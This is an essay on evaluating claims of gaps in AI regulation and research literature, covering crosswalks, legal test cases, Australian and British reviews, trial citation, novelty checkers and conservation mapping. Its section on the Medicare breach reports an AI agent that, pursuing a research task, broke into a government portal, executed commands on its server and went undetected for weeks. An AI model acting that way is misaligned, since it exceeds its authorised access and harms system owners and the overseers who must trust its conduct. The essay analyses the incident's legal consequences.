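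Human raters disagreed about zeros as well. In 6 of the 30 comparisons, one researcher gave a 0 and the other two gave at least 1. For example, the three researchers scored the British agenda against the US action plan on security as 0, 2 and 3. All three gave a 0 in only 3 comparisons.

A similarity score would be poor evidence of a gap even if models and people agreed perfectly. Two documents with the same vague sentence about transparency would score 5, while two that regulate it thoroughly but differently could score 0. Semitsu and colleagues recommend the procedure for drafts that a person reviews, and they would combine several models. For gap claims, the extracted passages are more useful than the scores because a reader can check them against the documents.

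### Crosswalks that go out of date

A crosswalk links particular versions of two documents, and either can change. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, a list of mappings to the AI RMF, includes one from January 2023 that covers the proposed AI Act. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 after extensive changes. For example, the recital that explains human oversight was number 48 in the proposal and is number 73 in the Act, so even a correct reference to the proposal now gives the wrong recital number for the Act.

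Crosswalks can also become outdated when they refer to drafts of standards. NIST's *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023) linked the framework to the final draft of a standard on AI risk management. NIST later replaced it with a crosswalk to the published standard and now lists the old one as superseded. NIST also hosts a crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, which still refers to the final draft of that standard.

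The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act in 2026. According to a law firm's note, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), these were the first formal amendments since the Act's adoption, and they came into force on 27 July, three days after publication. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended Act, lists eleven changes. The Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

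The postponement makes older crosswalks wrong in a way that is easy to miss. The Commission's page labels passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 14 has no such label, so a mapper who checked its wording would find the old link to Map 3.5 still accurate. But a reader in December 2026 who relied on the original timetable would think the recruitment company already had to provide human oversight, when that duty is still a year away. If coverage requires a rule that applies now, the reader would be counting coverage that does not yet exist.

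The Omnibus also turned some blanks into false gaps. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes two new prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026, one on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent and one on AI that produces sexual images of children. Suppose a crosswalk from June 2026 had a row for fake intimate images and a blank under the Act's prohibited practices. The blank was correct when the mapper entered it, but an unchanged table would still show it after the Act gained a specific prohibition on 27 July and after that prohibition began to apply on 2 December.

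Before repeating a gap from a crosswalk, a researcher should find out which version of each document the mapper used and check for later amendments. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes this quick for the AI Act by showing the whole law with every addition in green and every deletion in red. If the article cited in a crosswalk cell has no green or red text, the researcher only needs to check its date of application. The version the mapper used is sometimes unclear. For example, the Secure Controls Framework mapping, dated March 2026, refers to "ISO 42001:2024" in its page header and "ISO 42001:2023" on the line below.

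## Legal analysis, test cases and incidents

Generally applicable law may cover a risk that no AI framework mentions. This law was not written for AI but governs what AI systems and their makers do. Archives such as AGORA leave most of it out, so scores and crosswalks seldom include it. Lawyers find it by taking a set of facts and asking which rule applies, who must act, who can enforce the rule and what remedy follows.

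### Working through one case

Suppose a British employer uses AI software to screen job applications. The software has learned from past hiring to mark down people with career breaks, and it rejects a well-qualified woman who spent three years raising children.

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits practices that put women at a particular disadvantage unless the employer can justify them. This applies whether a manager or a program sifts job applications. The duty falls on the employer, even if another company supplied the software. A woman affected can go to an employment tribunal, which can award compensation, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate the employer.

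But the woman received a two-line rejection and has no reason to suspect the software. She could ask for the data the employer holds about her, but few people do that after an ordinary rejection. The protection fails because nobody who could enforce the rule knows that the employer has broken it. An analyst who searched only for laws on AI in hiring would wrongly report a gap in the law. A lawyer who found the Equality Act and assumed that it protects her would also be wrong.

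Changing one fact in a test case can change which rules apply. If the software only ranked applicants and a manager made the final choice, data protection rules on automated decisions might not apply, but the Equality Act still would.

### Why a remedy may be missing

A case may end without a remedy because no rule covers it, lawmakers chose not to make one, nobody enforces the rule, or the rule is unclear.

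New harms are the most likely to have no rule against them. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), a report by the Australian government's independent economic advisers, gives the example of fake sexual images of real people. These were difficult and expensive to make before AI, but with AI they spread quickly online. In 2024 Australia made it an offence to share sexual images without consent, whether real or fake.

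A grid of scores doesn't distinguish deliberate silence from oversight. In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails", such as testing and risk planning, for AI in high-risk settings. By December 2025 it had moved away from them in favour of existing laws, so Australia had no general AI law because ministers had decided against one. Evidence that a silence is deliberate comes from consultation papers, rejected bills and express exclusions, such as the exclusion of national defence from the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. A gap claim can still be true where the silence is deliberate, but the claimant can't say that lawmakers overlooked the risk, and has to answer their reasons.

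A rule can also exist without enforcement. The Productivity Commission notes that Japan's AI law appears to impose minimal responsibilities and contains no enforcement measures. Elsewhere, a regulator may have strong powers but never use them, and readers can learn this only from its record of investigations and fines.

Rules are often unclear when old definitions are applied to new supply chains. The Australian Treasury's review of consumer law found that the definition of "manufacturer" may need amending to clarify which businesses in the AI supply chain have obligations. If a court held that the current definition already covers a company that adapts someone else's model, that would show the apparent gap had never existed.

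### Whether existing law already reaches AI

In April 2023, four US agencies that enforce consumer protection, credit, employment and civil rights laws said in a joint statement that their existing legal powers applied to automated systems just as they did to other practices.

The statement described how the agencies understood statutes that Congress had already passed, and those statutes bind companies whatever the agencies' current view. Enforcement has changed more. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing liability for disparate impact, which arises when a practice unintentionally disadvantages a group. Biased software typically does harm this way. A rejected applicant can still sue an employer under the Civil Rights Act, but she is less likely to get a federal agency's help. The 2023 statement is therefore still a fair description of much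 of the law, but a poor guide to how the agencies will enforce it.

The case for relying on existing law is strongest when the harm is familiar, as with discrimination in hiring, which long predates hiring software. The Productivity Commission argues that a rule confined to one technology creates a loophole for people who cause the same harm by other means, and discourages firms from adopting the technology even where it would be no more harmful. A new statute may also duplicate an existing one, and companies may have to wait for courts to settle what the new one means. General laws can apply to situations their drafters did not foresee, as competition and financial rules do when AI agents deal with one another.

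Supporters of AI-specific rules can accept most of this and still argue that general law depends on facts that AI makes hard to establish. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, told the Productivity Commission that the complexity and opacity of AI systems and their supply chains make existing laws extremely difficult to apply. The Commission replied that this is true of some laws but not all. If nobody recorded why a system refused a loan, the customer may be unable to prove the refusal was unlawful. A duty to test systems and keep records would produce the evidence needed to apply older laws.

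Criminal law has a further problem, because most serious offences require a guilty state of mind, which American lawyers call scienter. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) questions federal enforcers' confidence in existing law because prosecutors may struggle to find any person or company culpable when an AI agent commits the misconduct.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what a rule requires someone to prove. A rule about outcomes, such as the one in the hiring case, is fairly easy to apply to AI because the employer's intention doesn't matter, but a rule about intention is hard to apply if software chose the act.

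General law also often applies after harm has occurred, through punishment or compensation, which is of little help if the harm is very large or irreversible. The Productivity Commission accepts that technology-neutral rules sometimes aren't enough, and cites the design standards that car models must meet before they can be imported into Australia. An advocate of AI rules could argue that the most capable models need similar standards.

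### Scenario studies of British law

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, concluded in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that Britain's scattered rules had significant gaps. The report drew on desk research, two expert roundtables, a nationally representative survey and a legal analysis by AWO, a law firm and consultancy. The legal analysis found that safeguards for AI-assisted decisions don't properly protect people.

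The Institute's first recommendation was to rethink parts of a data protection bill then before Parliament. That bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Its successor, passed in 2025, relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions but kept safeguards such as the right to ask for human intervention. Even a sound finding of weak protection doesn't ensure that legislators will strengthen the rules.

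AWO later tested the law against four scenarios involving advanced AI assistants. In one, an assistant gradually reinforces an ideological stance until the user's political views become more intolerant. According to the law firm Wiggin, the study considered how areas of law including data protection, consumer, contract and human rights law would apply. Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* reports significant legal gaps in all four scenarios and describes the existing coverage as an awkward fit.

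MLex's summary, *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds*, quotes a stronger phrase, "no meaningful protection". The phrase describes how effective the law is, so restating it as "no law applies" would turn a finding about weak provisions into a false claim of a gap.

The choice of scenarios also limits what such a study can show. A single case without a remedy proves a gap for those facts, so choosing hard cases is legitimate. But analysts who choose cases to illustrate a technology's dangers will usually find gaps, so four failures in four cases can't be used to estimate how often the law fails users.

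Analysts could check their standard by including a case with a known remedy, such as a customer who pays for an assistant that never works, which the Consumer Rights Act 2015 covers. If they found no effective protection there either, their standard would be too strict to separate a gap from the ordinary difficulty of using the law.

Scenarios can also target a suspected weakness in how rights are structured. Tennison describes a project in which AWO examined the remedies available in three cases where the people affected by an algorithm were not the people its data described. In one, a police force used historical crime data. Data protection law gives most of its rights to the person the data is about, so a resident whom the police stop because of other people's records may have no rights under it. A lawyer would then have to check whether equality law or public law provides a remedy.

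### The Council of Europe's feasibility study

In September 2019 the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, set up a committee, CAHAI, to examine the feasibility and possible elements of a legal framework for AI. A later Council of Europe document quotes the committee's draft study, which claimed that no international legal instrument was specifically tailored to AI and that existing international and national instruments left gaps in protection.

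The first claim was easy to check because there are few treaties and states publish them. The second claim did not follow from the first. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial whether a judge relies on a clerk or a computer program, so anyone claiming a gap would have to show where such rights fail when the state or a company uses AI.

CAHAI adopted the study in December 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI*. The study's main conclusion, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *The Council of Europe publishes feasibility study on developing a legal instrument*, was that current regulation did not create the legal certainty, trust and level playing field needed to guide AI's development. This is a demanding standard, because even if every harm had a rule against it, companies could still be uncertain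 how courts would apply those rules.

Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework* lists the options the committee considered. States could add a protocol to the European Convention, update the treaties on cybercrime and data protection, or adopt a new convention. They chose a new convention, which opened for signature in September 2024.

That made the first claim out of date, so the 2020 study is no longer evidence that no international treaty on AI exists. The second claim may still hold in part, because the convention lets each state decide whether to apply its principles directly to private companies or address their risks in other ways. The convention's adoption doesn't prove that the study was right about the gaps, because states sign treaties for many reasons and the committee's mandate was to examine a new framework.

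### The Australian gap reviews

The Productivity Commission reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how to proceed. According to the law firm Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), the Commission's interim report recommended pausing all work on mandatory guardrails while agencies reviewed current law for gaps. The final report of December 2025 made AI-specific rules a last resort, for when neither adapting existing frameworks nor making technology-neutral rules would be enough.

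The Productivity Commission wants the agency that already regulates a field to review it. The agency should ask how people use AI, or soon will, and how much that use adds to the risk of serious harm compared with a world without AI. It should also work out who can influence the outcome, and whether better guidance, better enforcement or a modified rule would deal with the added risk.

Comparing the situation with a world without AI is useful, but most gap claims don't do this. AI can make fraud more common, for example, but fraud is already illegal and the law plainly applies to fraudsters who use AI, so the review would first consider better-funded regulators or higher penalties. A separate problem arises when a law covers the harm but AI makes it hard to establish who is liable, perhaps because several companies contributed to a system or nobody can reconstruct what caused its output.

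The Productivity Commission recommends using the review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, as a template. That review found existing legislation largely appropriate for AI, though terms such as "manufacturer" and "sponsor" might need amending. The review was manageable because its legal part covered one statute, but many of its findings called for further review. The Commission wants future reviews to specify which harms each proposed change would address and who should do any remaining work.

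Critics mostly objected to pausing work on the guardrails until the gap reviews were finished. The Law Council of Australia's *Harnessing data and digital technology*, a response to the interim report, supported gap reviews but opposed the pause. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* argued that delaying safeguards could expose people to significant harm. The Human Technology Institute proposed a quick review of the main areas of law while work on the guardrails continued.

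The Commission replied that guardrails designed without the reviews could not be fitted to the rest of the law. This argument is good if the reviews finish soon. But if AI-specific rules must wait for them, an unfinished review has the same practical effect as a finding that no gap exists. The Commission called the work urgent but set no date to finish it.

The government had already adopted much of this approach in its National AI Plan, published shortly before the final report. In April 2026 the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) repeated that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. The completed reviews the Commission knew of covered health care, therapeutic goods and consumer law, but not computer crime.

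### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs events from documents tabled in parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the safeguards typical of public models, had been assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the portal run by Services Australia.

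It found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September.

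The main existing offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code. A prosecutor must prove that someone caused the access, that an access control system protected the data, and that the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an analysis of earlier incidents with AI agents by the law firm Sparke Helmore, also cites section 477.2, on unauthorised modification of data.

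In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that its models had accessed government websites in ways they weren't authorised to. That helps to establish one element of the offence, but knowledge is much harder to establish because the company apparently discovered the access only in August. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences, since an agent can't legally hold intent or knowledge and a prosecutor would have to attribute them to a person or company.

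Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the same outlet that Australia should prosecute. The Criminal Code lets a court attribute intention to a company that tacitly permitted an offence or whose culture encouraged it. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI met this test by running the agent with internet access and without the usual safeguards, but it is unclear whether a court would agree.

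The Privacy Act probably offered little help. It requires organisations to protect the personal information they hold and to report serious breaches of it. Those duties would have fallen on Services Australia, and only if the agent had accessed personal information.

| What went wrong | What was already in place | Likely kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| The agent entered the portal without permission | Offences of unauthorised access and modification | Unclear rule, because intention and knowledge are hard to attribute |
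| A flaw let an outsider run instructions on the server | Services Australia's own security requirements | A rule that someone broke, or a flaw that reasonable security missed |
| OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the breach to report it | Apparently no reporting duty on the developer | Missing rule |
| Officials were slow to notice the email and pass it on | Procedures designed for malicious attacks | Procedures that didn't fit the event |

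The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's own incident management processes were not designed to identify and respond to novel events of this kind. It recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, which suggests that the reviewers knew of no adequate existing duty.

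On 10 November the government announced that it had accepted all 18 recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents rapidly. Another proposal was an offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a company's AI model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia already has an offence of this form for foreign bribery. The new offence would avoid the problem Hattie described, because the prosecutor would examine the company's precautions instead of its intention.

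Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. The government had already forecast national AI standards, so the breach was not the only reason for the change of policy. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported in September that laws from 2027 might include mandatory breach reporting.

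A government that accepts a recommendation to consider a rule has not yet made the rule. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review set no reporting duty and no start date. An analyst who scored the acceptance as a provision would report coverage that does not exist.

### What an incident can prove

An incident shows that a harm can happen and gives lawyers real facts to analyse. It can't by itself show whether a rule was missing or broken. Suppose a risk is equally likely to have no rule, an unenforced rule or an enforced rule, and the chance of an incident in a given year is 0.5 without a rule, 0.5 with an unenforced one and 0.1 with an enforced one. After an incident, the probability of an enforced rule falls from 0.33 to 0.09. The other two probabilities rise to 0.45 each, so the incident gives no reason to think a missing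 rule is more likely than an unenforced one.

A useful test is whether the harm would still have happened if everyone had obeyed the existing rules. In the Medicare case, OpenAI may have complied with section 478.1 while its agent broke into the portal, if nobody at the company intended or knew of the access in June. That points to a missing duty to contain agents during testing. Walsh's remedy was to disconnect the computer from the internet, which the computer offences don't expressly require. Before calling this a gap, a lawyer would still need to check whether negligence law imposes a similar duty and whether anyone suffered a loss that a court would compensate.

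A requirement to report within three days of discovery could have removed most of the 29-day delay, but not the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. Shortening those 54 days would take a duty to monitor agents, and neither duty would shorten the time officials take to read their email.

An absence of reported incidents is even weaker evidence. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal only after OpenAI emailed it, and OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed old runs. According to Information Age, OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" of adverse activity by its models. Someone who checked the public record in early August would have missed the Medicare breach and probably most of the others.

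For a harm like this to become public, somebody has to detect it, trace it to an AI system, report it, and publish the report. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of happening, one incident in 16 becomes public on average, and there is a 52 per cent chance that none of ten incidents does. A record with no incidents is more informative in aviation, where operators have to report accidents and investigators examine crashes.

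Even a reliable record with no incidents doesn't show whether a rule exists. There may be no incidents because existing rules work, because companies are careful without them, or because few people use the technology yet. A duty to report incidents would make a later absence of reports more informative. It would also increase the number of reported incidents in its first years, so anyone who compared the counts before and after could wrongly conclude that AI had become more dangerous.

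## How past gap claims have turned out

The best time to check a gap claim is years later, when somebody has collected the literature its author should have found. Medicine is well suited to this because meta-analyses, which pool the results of similar trials, list the trials on a given question.

### Trials that overlooked earlier trials

Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, studied 1,523 randomised trials from 1963 to 2004, drawn from 227 meta-analyses published in 2004. For each trial, they identified the trials in the same meta-analysis that had appeared more than a year earlier and calculated the share that its report cited. The median share was 0.21. Weighting the earlier trials by number of patients raised it only to 0.24, so authors were not favouring the larger trials. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five earlier trials to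 cite, 254 cited none and 257 cited one.

The median report cited two earlier trials, however many there were. A trial that cites two of five predecessors scores 0.4 and one that cites two of twenty scores 0.1, so the low median score partly reflects a habit of citing about two trials. Kent Anderson made a similar point in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, in 2011. He thought that authors cite a few predecessors as a matter of form, that journals trim reference lists, and that Robinson and Goodman could have asked some authors for their reasons. Robinson and Goodman found it implausible that lack of space forced anyone to cite only two trials, but they accepted that authors might have considered the uncited trials when planning their own.

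Later evidence is mixed on whether researchers read more earlier work than they cite. *The citation of relevant systematic reviews and randomised trials* found that only 41 per cent of published trial protocols cited a review or trial that had informed the design, so the protocols give little evidence of unreported reading. But *Why do authors derive new cardiovascular clinical prediction rules*, a study of formulas for estimating heart risk, found that more than half of the authors who answered a survey said they had searched systematically for existing rules, although none of their papers mentioned it. Either the papers left out these searches or the respondents overstated how much they had searched.

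Citing few earlier studies is therefore weak evidence that authors didn't know about them. Explicit claims to be first are easier to judge. Robinson and Goodman found several trials whose authors claimed to be first although many trials had preceded theirs. Anderson notes that such claims were more common among trials that cited the smallest share of their predecessors, but also occurred among those that cited the largest share. Some may have been defensible on a narrow reading, because a meta-analysis can pool trials that differ in dose or patient age. A trial can be the first of a drug in people over 80 without being the first of that drug, but the paper has to state that restriction.

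Claims to be first are common enough to matter. For *Randomised trial reports continue to be islands of evidence*, Clarke and Hopewell (2013) read the 35 trial reports in the May 2012 issues of five leading medical journals. Five of the introductions presented the trial as the first, and all five claims may have been true.

A belief in a gap can also stop people from looking for evidence against it. *Redundant trials can be prevented* (Kim and Hasford, 2020) summarises a 2015 survey of people who design and run trials. Of 84 respondents, 62 thought a meta-analysis should inform whether a trial is needed, and 42 had used one that way. The main obstacle they gave was lack of time, followed by a belief that the new trial was the first in its area. The response rate was only 17 per cent, and those who answered were probably keener on reviews than those who didn't.

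### Aprotinin

Surgeons used the drug aprotinin to reduce bleeding during heart operations. Fergusson and colleagues (2005) ran a cumulative meta-analysis of 64 randomised trials of the drug from 1987 to 2002, adding trials in order of publication and recalculating the pooled result each time. By the twelfth trial, in 1992, the odds ratio for needing a blood transfusion had settled at 0.25, which means that if half of untreated patients needed blood, about 20 per cent of treated patients would. The next 52 trials assigned nearly 3,000 more patients to control groups, and the upper end of the confidence interval stayed at or below 0.65 throughout.

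Reports of these trials cited on average 20 per cent of the relevant earlier trials. The largest trial had 1,784 patients, 28 times as many as the median trial, but only 7 of 44 later reports cited it.

This is a false gap, but it concerns only bleeding. The later BART trial found that patients on aprotinin were about 1.5 times as likely to die as patients on the alternative drugs, lysine analogues (95 per cent interval 1.06 to 2.22). The maker withdrew the drug. Rosén (2009), in *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses*, re-examined a 2007 Cochrane review that had pooled 52 studies reporting deaths and found no higher risk of death than with placebo. The largest, the study with 1,784 patients, turned out not to be properly randomised. Of the other 51, seven had deaths among their stated objectives, 16 had a specified follow-up period, and none was large enough to detect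 a difference in mortality.

Someone who counted studies in 2007 would have found 52 on aprotinin and death and called the question well covered, a case of false coverage. By then, two observational studies, with 4,374 and 78,199 patients, had reported about 50 and 60 per cent higher odds of death. Rosén thinks regulators trusted the small trials too much and discounted these two studies because they were not randomised.

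David Henry, one of the Cochrane reviewers, replied that a central purpose of reviews is to pool outcomes that single trials are too small to study. Leaving out the doubtful study moved the estimated risk ratio for death against placebo only from 0.90 to 1.02, and an updated review still found no excess deaths. But he accepted that reports of small trials may omit rare deaths, which would hide a difference. The interval around 1.02 ran from 0.71 to 1.47, so the randomised evidence could not rule out a rise in deaths of nearly half.

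### Problems listed as open

Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney ran thousands of queries through OpenAI's GPT-5 and found published solutions to ten problems marked open, and partial results on eleven others.

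Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems that had been open for decades. Bloom, whose site listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" meant only that he knew of no paper that solved the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, confirmed that the model had found solutions in the literature.

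Bloom's label was accurate by his own definition. It described what one well-informed person knew, but readers took it as a claim about what all mathematicians knew. The first announcement then presented each correction of a false gap as a discovery. The phrase "listed as open", used in earlier posts about the search, would have distinguished corrections from discoveries.

Early in 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems still marked open on the site and settling 13. Five solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight problems already had answers in the literature. At least 8 of the 700 were therefore false gaps, and there may be more, because nobody established that the remaining 687 had no published solution. The rate of 8 in 13 is more relevant to announcements that a gap has been filled, because problems that a machine solves quickly are disproportionately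 ones that somebody has already solved. The researchers concluded that these had stayed open because they were obscure, not difficult. Anyone who easily fills a supposed gap has a reason to search again for earlier work.

### Machine judgments of novelty

Several teams now use language models to judge whether research is new. In *PRISM*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested how well the literature supports such judgments. They took 600 papers submitted to three machine learning conferences, with reviews by people and by five automated systems, and extracted every statement about novelty from the reviews. Software searched the database Semantic Scholar for earlier papers, and a model scored how well these supported each statement, from −2 to +2.

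For every human and machine reviewer, statements that a paper was novel were better supported than statements that it was not. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the method, in which a claim of novelty gains support whenever the search finds no close match, while a denial needs one specific earlier paper. The search also found only 34 per cent of the works that reviewers had cited.

If exactly one paper anticipates a submission, and the search has that same 34 per cent chance of finding it, the search will miss it about two times in three. A reviewer who wrongly praised the submission as new will then look well supported, and one who correctly objected will look unsupported.

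The scoring therefore favours reviewers who call things new. SEA, the system with the highest score, called the work new in 83 per cent of its novelty statements, compared with 62 per cent for human reviewers. DeepReview, the most sceptical system, did so in 41 per cent and scored lowest. Phan and colleagues warn that the score measures only support within the retrieved papers, yet they recommend SEA for checking novelty claims against the literature. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with their explanation of why SEA scored well.

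Designers can make this bias worse on purpose. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each claimed contribution with up to ten retrieved papers and reports whether any of them refutes its novelty. If the system can't verify the quotations behind a refutation, it automatically changes the verdict to "cannot refute". The team chose this rule because a false accusation harms authors more than a missed precedent does. They state that "cannot refute" means only that no retrieved paper refutes the claim, and warn that authors could evade the search by using vague terms.

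*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system for drafting research papers in which the agent that reviews the literature presumes that the central claim is already known and tries to show that it is. If it succeeds, the system must reformulate the contribution or show that the earlier result doesn't include it. The paper reports no measure of how often this works and leaves the final judgment of novelty to people.

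In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often novelty checks accept work that has already been done and how often they reject work that is new. They had a model rewrite 95 recent papers as 380 research proposals, some lightly reworded and some recast from a different theoretical starting point. Each check received a proposal and a pool of up to 20 earlier papers that included the original, so it should have rejected the proposal as already done. They then removed the original and ran the check again, and this time it should have accepted the proposal. They also tested the checks on 400 generated ideas that researchers had not published by the pool's cutoff date but later published at least in part.

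| Novelty check | Copies rejected, original in pool (of 380) | Copies rejected, original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC, which compares words | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov, by Liu and colleagues | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

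The filter by Si and colleagues caught every copy because it rejects nearly everything. Removing the original reveals this, because a working check should then change its answer. A person can test a search the same way by asking whether the verdict would have been different without the paper that supposedly settles it.

ClaimNov splits each proposal into claims and compares them separately. This helped with 100 new ideas into which Liu and colleagues had inserted one contribution from an older paper. ClaimNov accepted 91 of them, and CoI-Agent accepted 76. ClaimNov was less successful at identifying the right precedent. It was tested on 160 cases where a conference reviewer had objected that an earlier paper already established a contribution. ClaimNov ranked that paper first in only 21 per cent of cases, though it was in the pool. Picking the paper with the most similar text was right in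 37 per cent.

These rates come from pools that always contained the original, so they don't measure whether a search would find it. Under those conditions, if a proposal has a 50 per cent chance of being new, a verdict of "new" from ClaimNov raises that chance to 97 per cent. If the search finds the original only 34 per cent of the time, as the PRISM figure suggests, the verdict raises it to about 60 per cent, and a perfect judge using the same search would raise it by about the same amount. The same model wrote the disguised proposals and judged them, which may have affected the scores.

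### Conservation gap analysis

Conservationists have been comparing what is needed with what exists for longer than AI researchers have. In the early 1980s the biologist J. Michael Scott and his colleagues mapped the ranges of endangered forest birds in Hawaii, laid a map of nature reserves over them, and found little overlap. The government later created a refuge at Hakalau, where several of the birds lived. The method spread and became known as gap analysis. Rodrigues and colleagues (2004) applied it worldwide to 11,633 species of mammals, amphibians, turtles and threatened birds, and found that about 12 per cent had no part of their mapped range in any protected area.

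The method can err in both directions. A range map includes land where the species doesn't live, such as the towns between two forests. A reserve there makes the species look protected, which is false coverage. Di Marco and colleagues (2017) found that range maps overstated the protection that planned reserves would give threatened mammals, compared with maps of suitable habitat. But a map may also leave out a population, or a database may lack a reserve that a village manages, and then the species looks unprotected when it isn't. Edwards and colleagues (1996) compared predictions of which species live in Utah's national parks with the species recorded there, and found both kinds of mistake. That test is imperfect, because a species that nobody has recorded in a park may still live there.

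Missed gaps and false gaps can offset each other in the total. Suppose 200 of 1,000 species have no protected population, and the maps wrongly show 30 per cent of these as protected and 5 per cent of the other 800 as unprotected. The analyst reports 180 gaps, of which 140 are real and 40 are false. That total is close to 200, but the list omits 60 species that belong on it. The total can be accurate enough for deciding whether to spend more on reserves even when the list is a poor guide to where to put them.

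Some protected areas, which conservationists call paper parks, exist in law but have no guards or budget. Coad and colleagues (2019) used management reports from 2,167 protected areas and found that fewer than a quarter had adequate staff and money. Counting only those areas, they estimated that 4 to 9 per cent of land mammals, birds and amphibians had enough of their range protected. This estimate isn't comparable with the 88 per cent of species that Rodrigues and colleagues counted as covered, because they accepted any overlap and Coad's team required a minimum share of the range. Managers also assessed their own resources, and may have had a reason to understate them. Still, the standard for how much land is enough and whether anyone looks after it both change the answer far more than a better range map would.

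### Who gains from a gap

Robinson, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Clinical trials cited for ignoring previous relevant research* (2011), said that journals look for novelty and that leaving out similar work can make a finding seem like more of a breakthrough. Researchers absorb this pressure as they learn to write. In 1990 the linguist John Swales described the usual structure of a research introduction, which he called creating a research space. The author establishes that a territory matters, establishes a niche in it, and then occupies the niche. The most common way to establish a niche is to point out a gap, so an author who has no gap to point out has trouble justifying the paper.

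Sandberg and Alvesson (2011) read 52 articles in management journals to see how the authors arrived at their research questions. Most used what Sandberg and Alvesson call gap-spotting, most often by pointing to something that others had neglected. Their main complaint was that this leaves the assumptions of the existing literature unchallenged. The finding also matters for judging gap claims, because if nearly every author claims a gap whether or not one exists, the claim itself is almost no evidence of a gap, and the only useful evidence is the search behind it.

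Authors also have little reason to search hard for earlier work. One reader of The Scholarly Kitchen recalled an eminent scientist's advice that one must search the earlier literature but "it is important not to search too hard". Peer review gives authors some incentive to search harder, because a reviewer who knows the missing paper can embarrass them, but the editor may not choose such a reviewer.

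In policy, the incentives depend on who is speaking. A campaign group that wants a new law gains from saying that no existing law applies, and so does a committee set up to consider a new treaty. A regulator may declare a gap to win powers and staff, or deny one to avoid blame for not having acted. Companies that dislike a proposed rule tend to say existing law is sufficient. These motives don't make a particular claim false, and there are usually motives on both sides. But when an agency says its powers suffice, or an advocate says they don't, each would probably have said so whether or not it was true.

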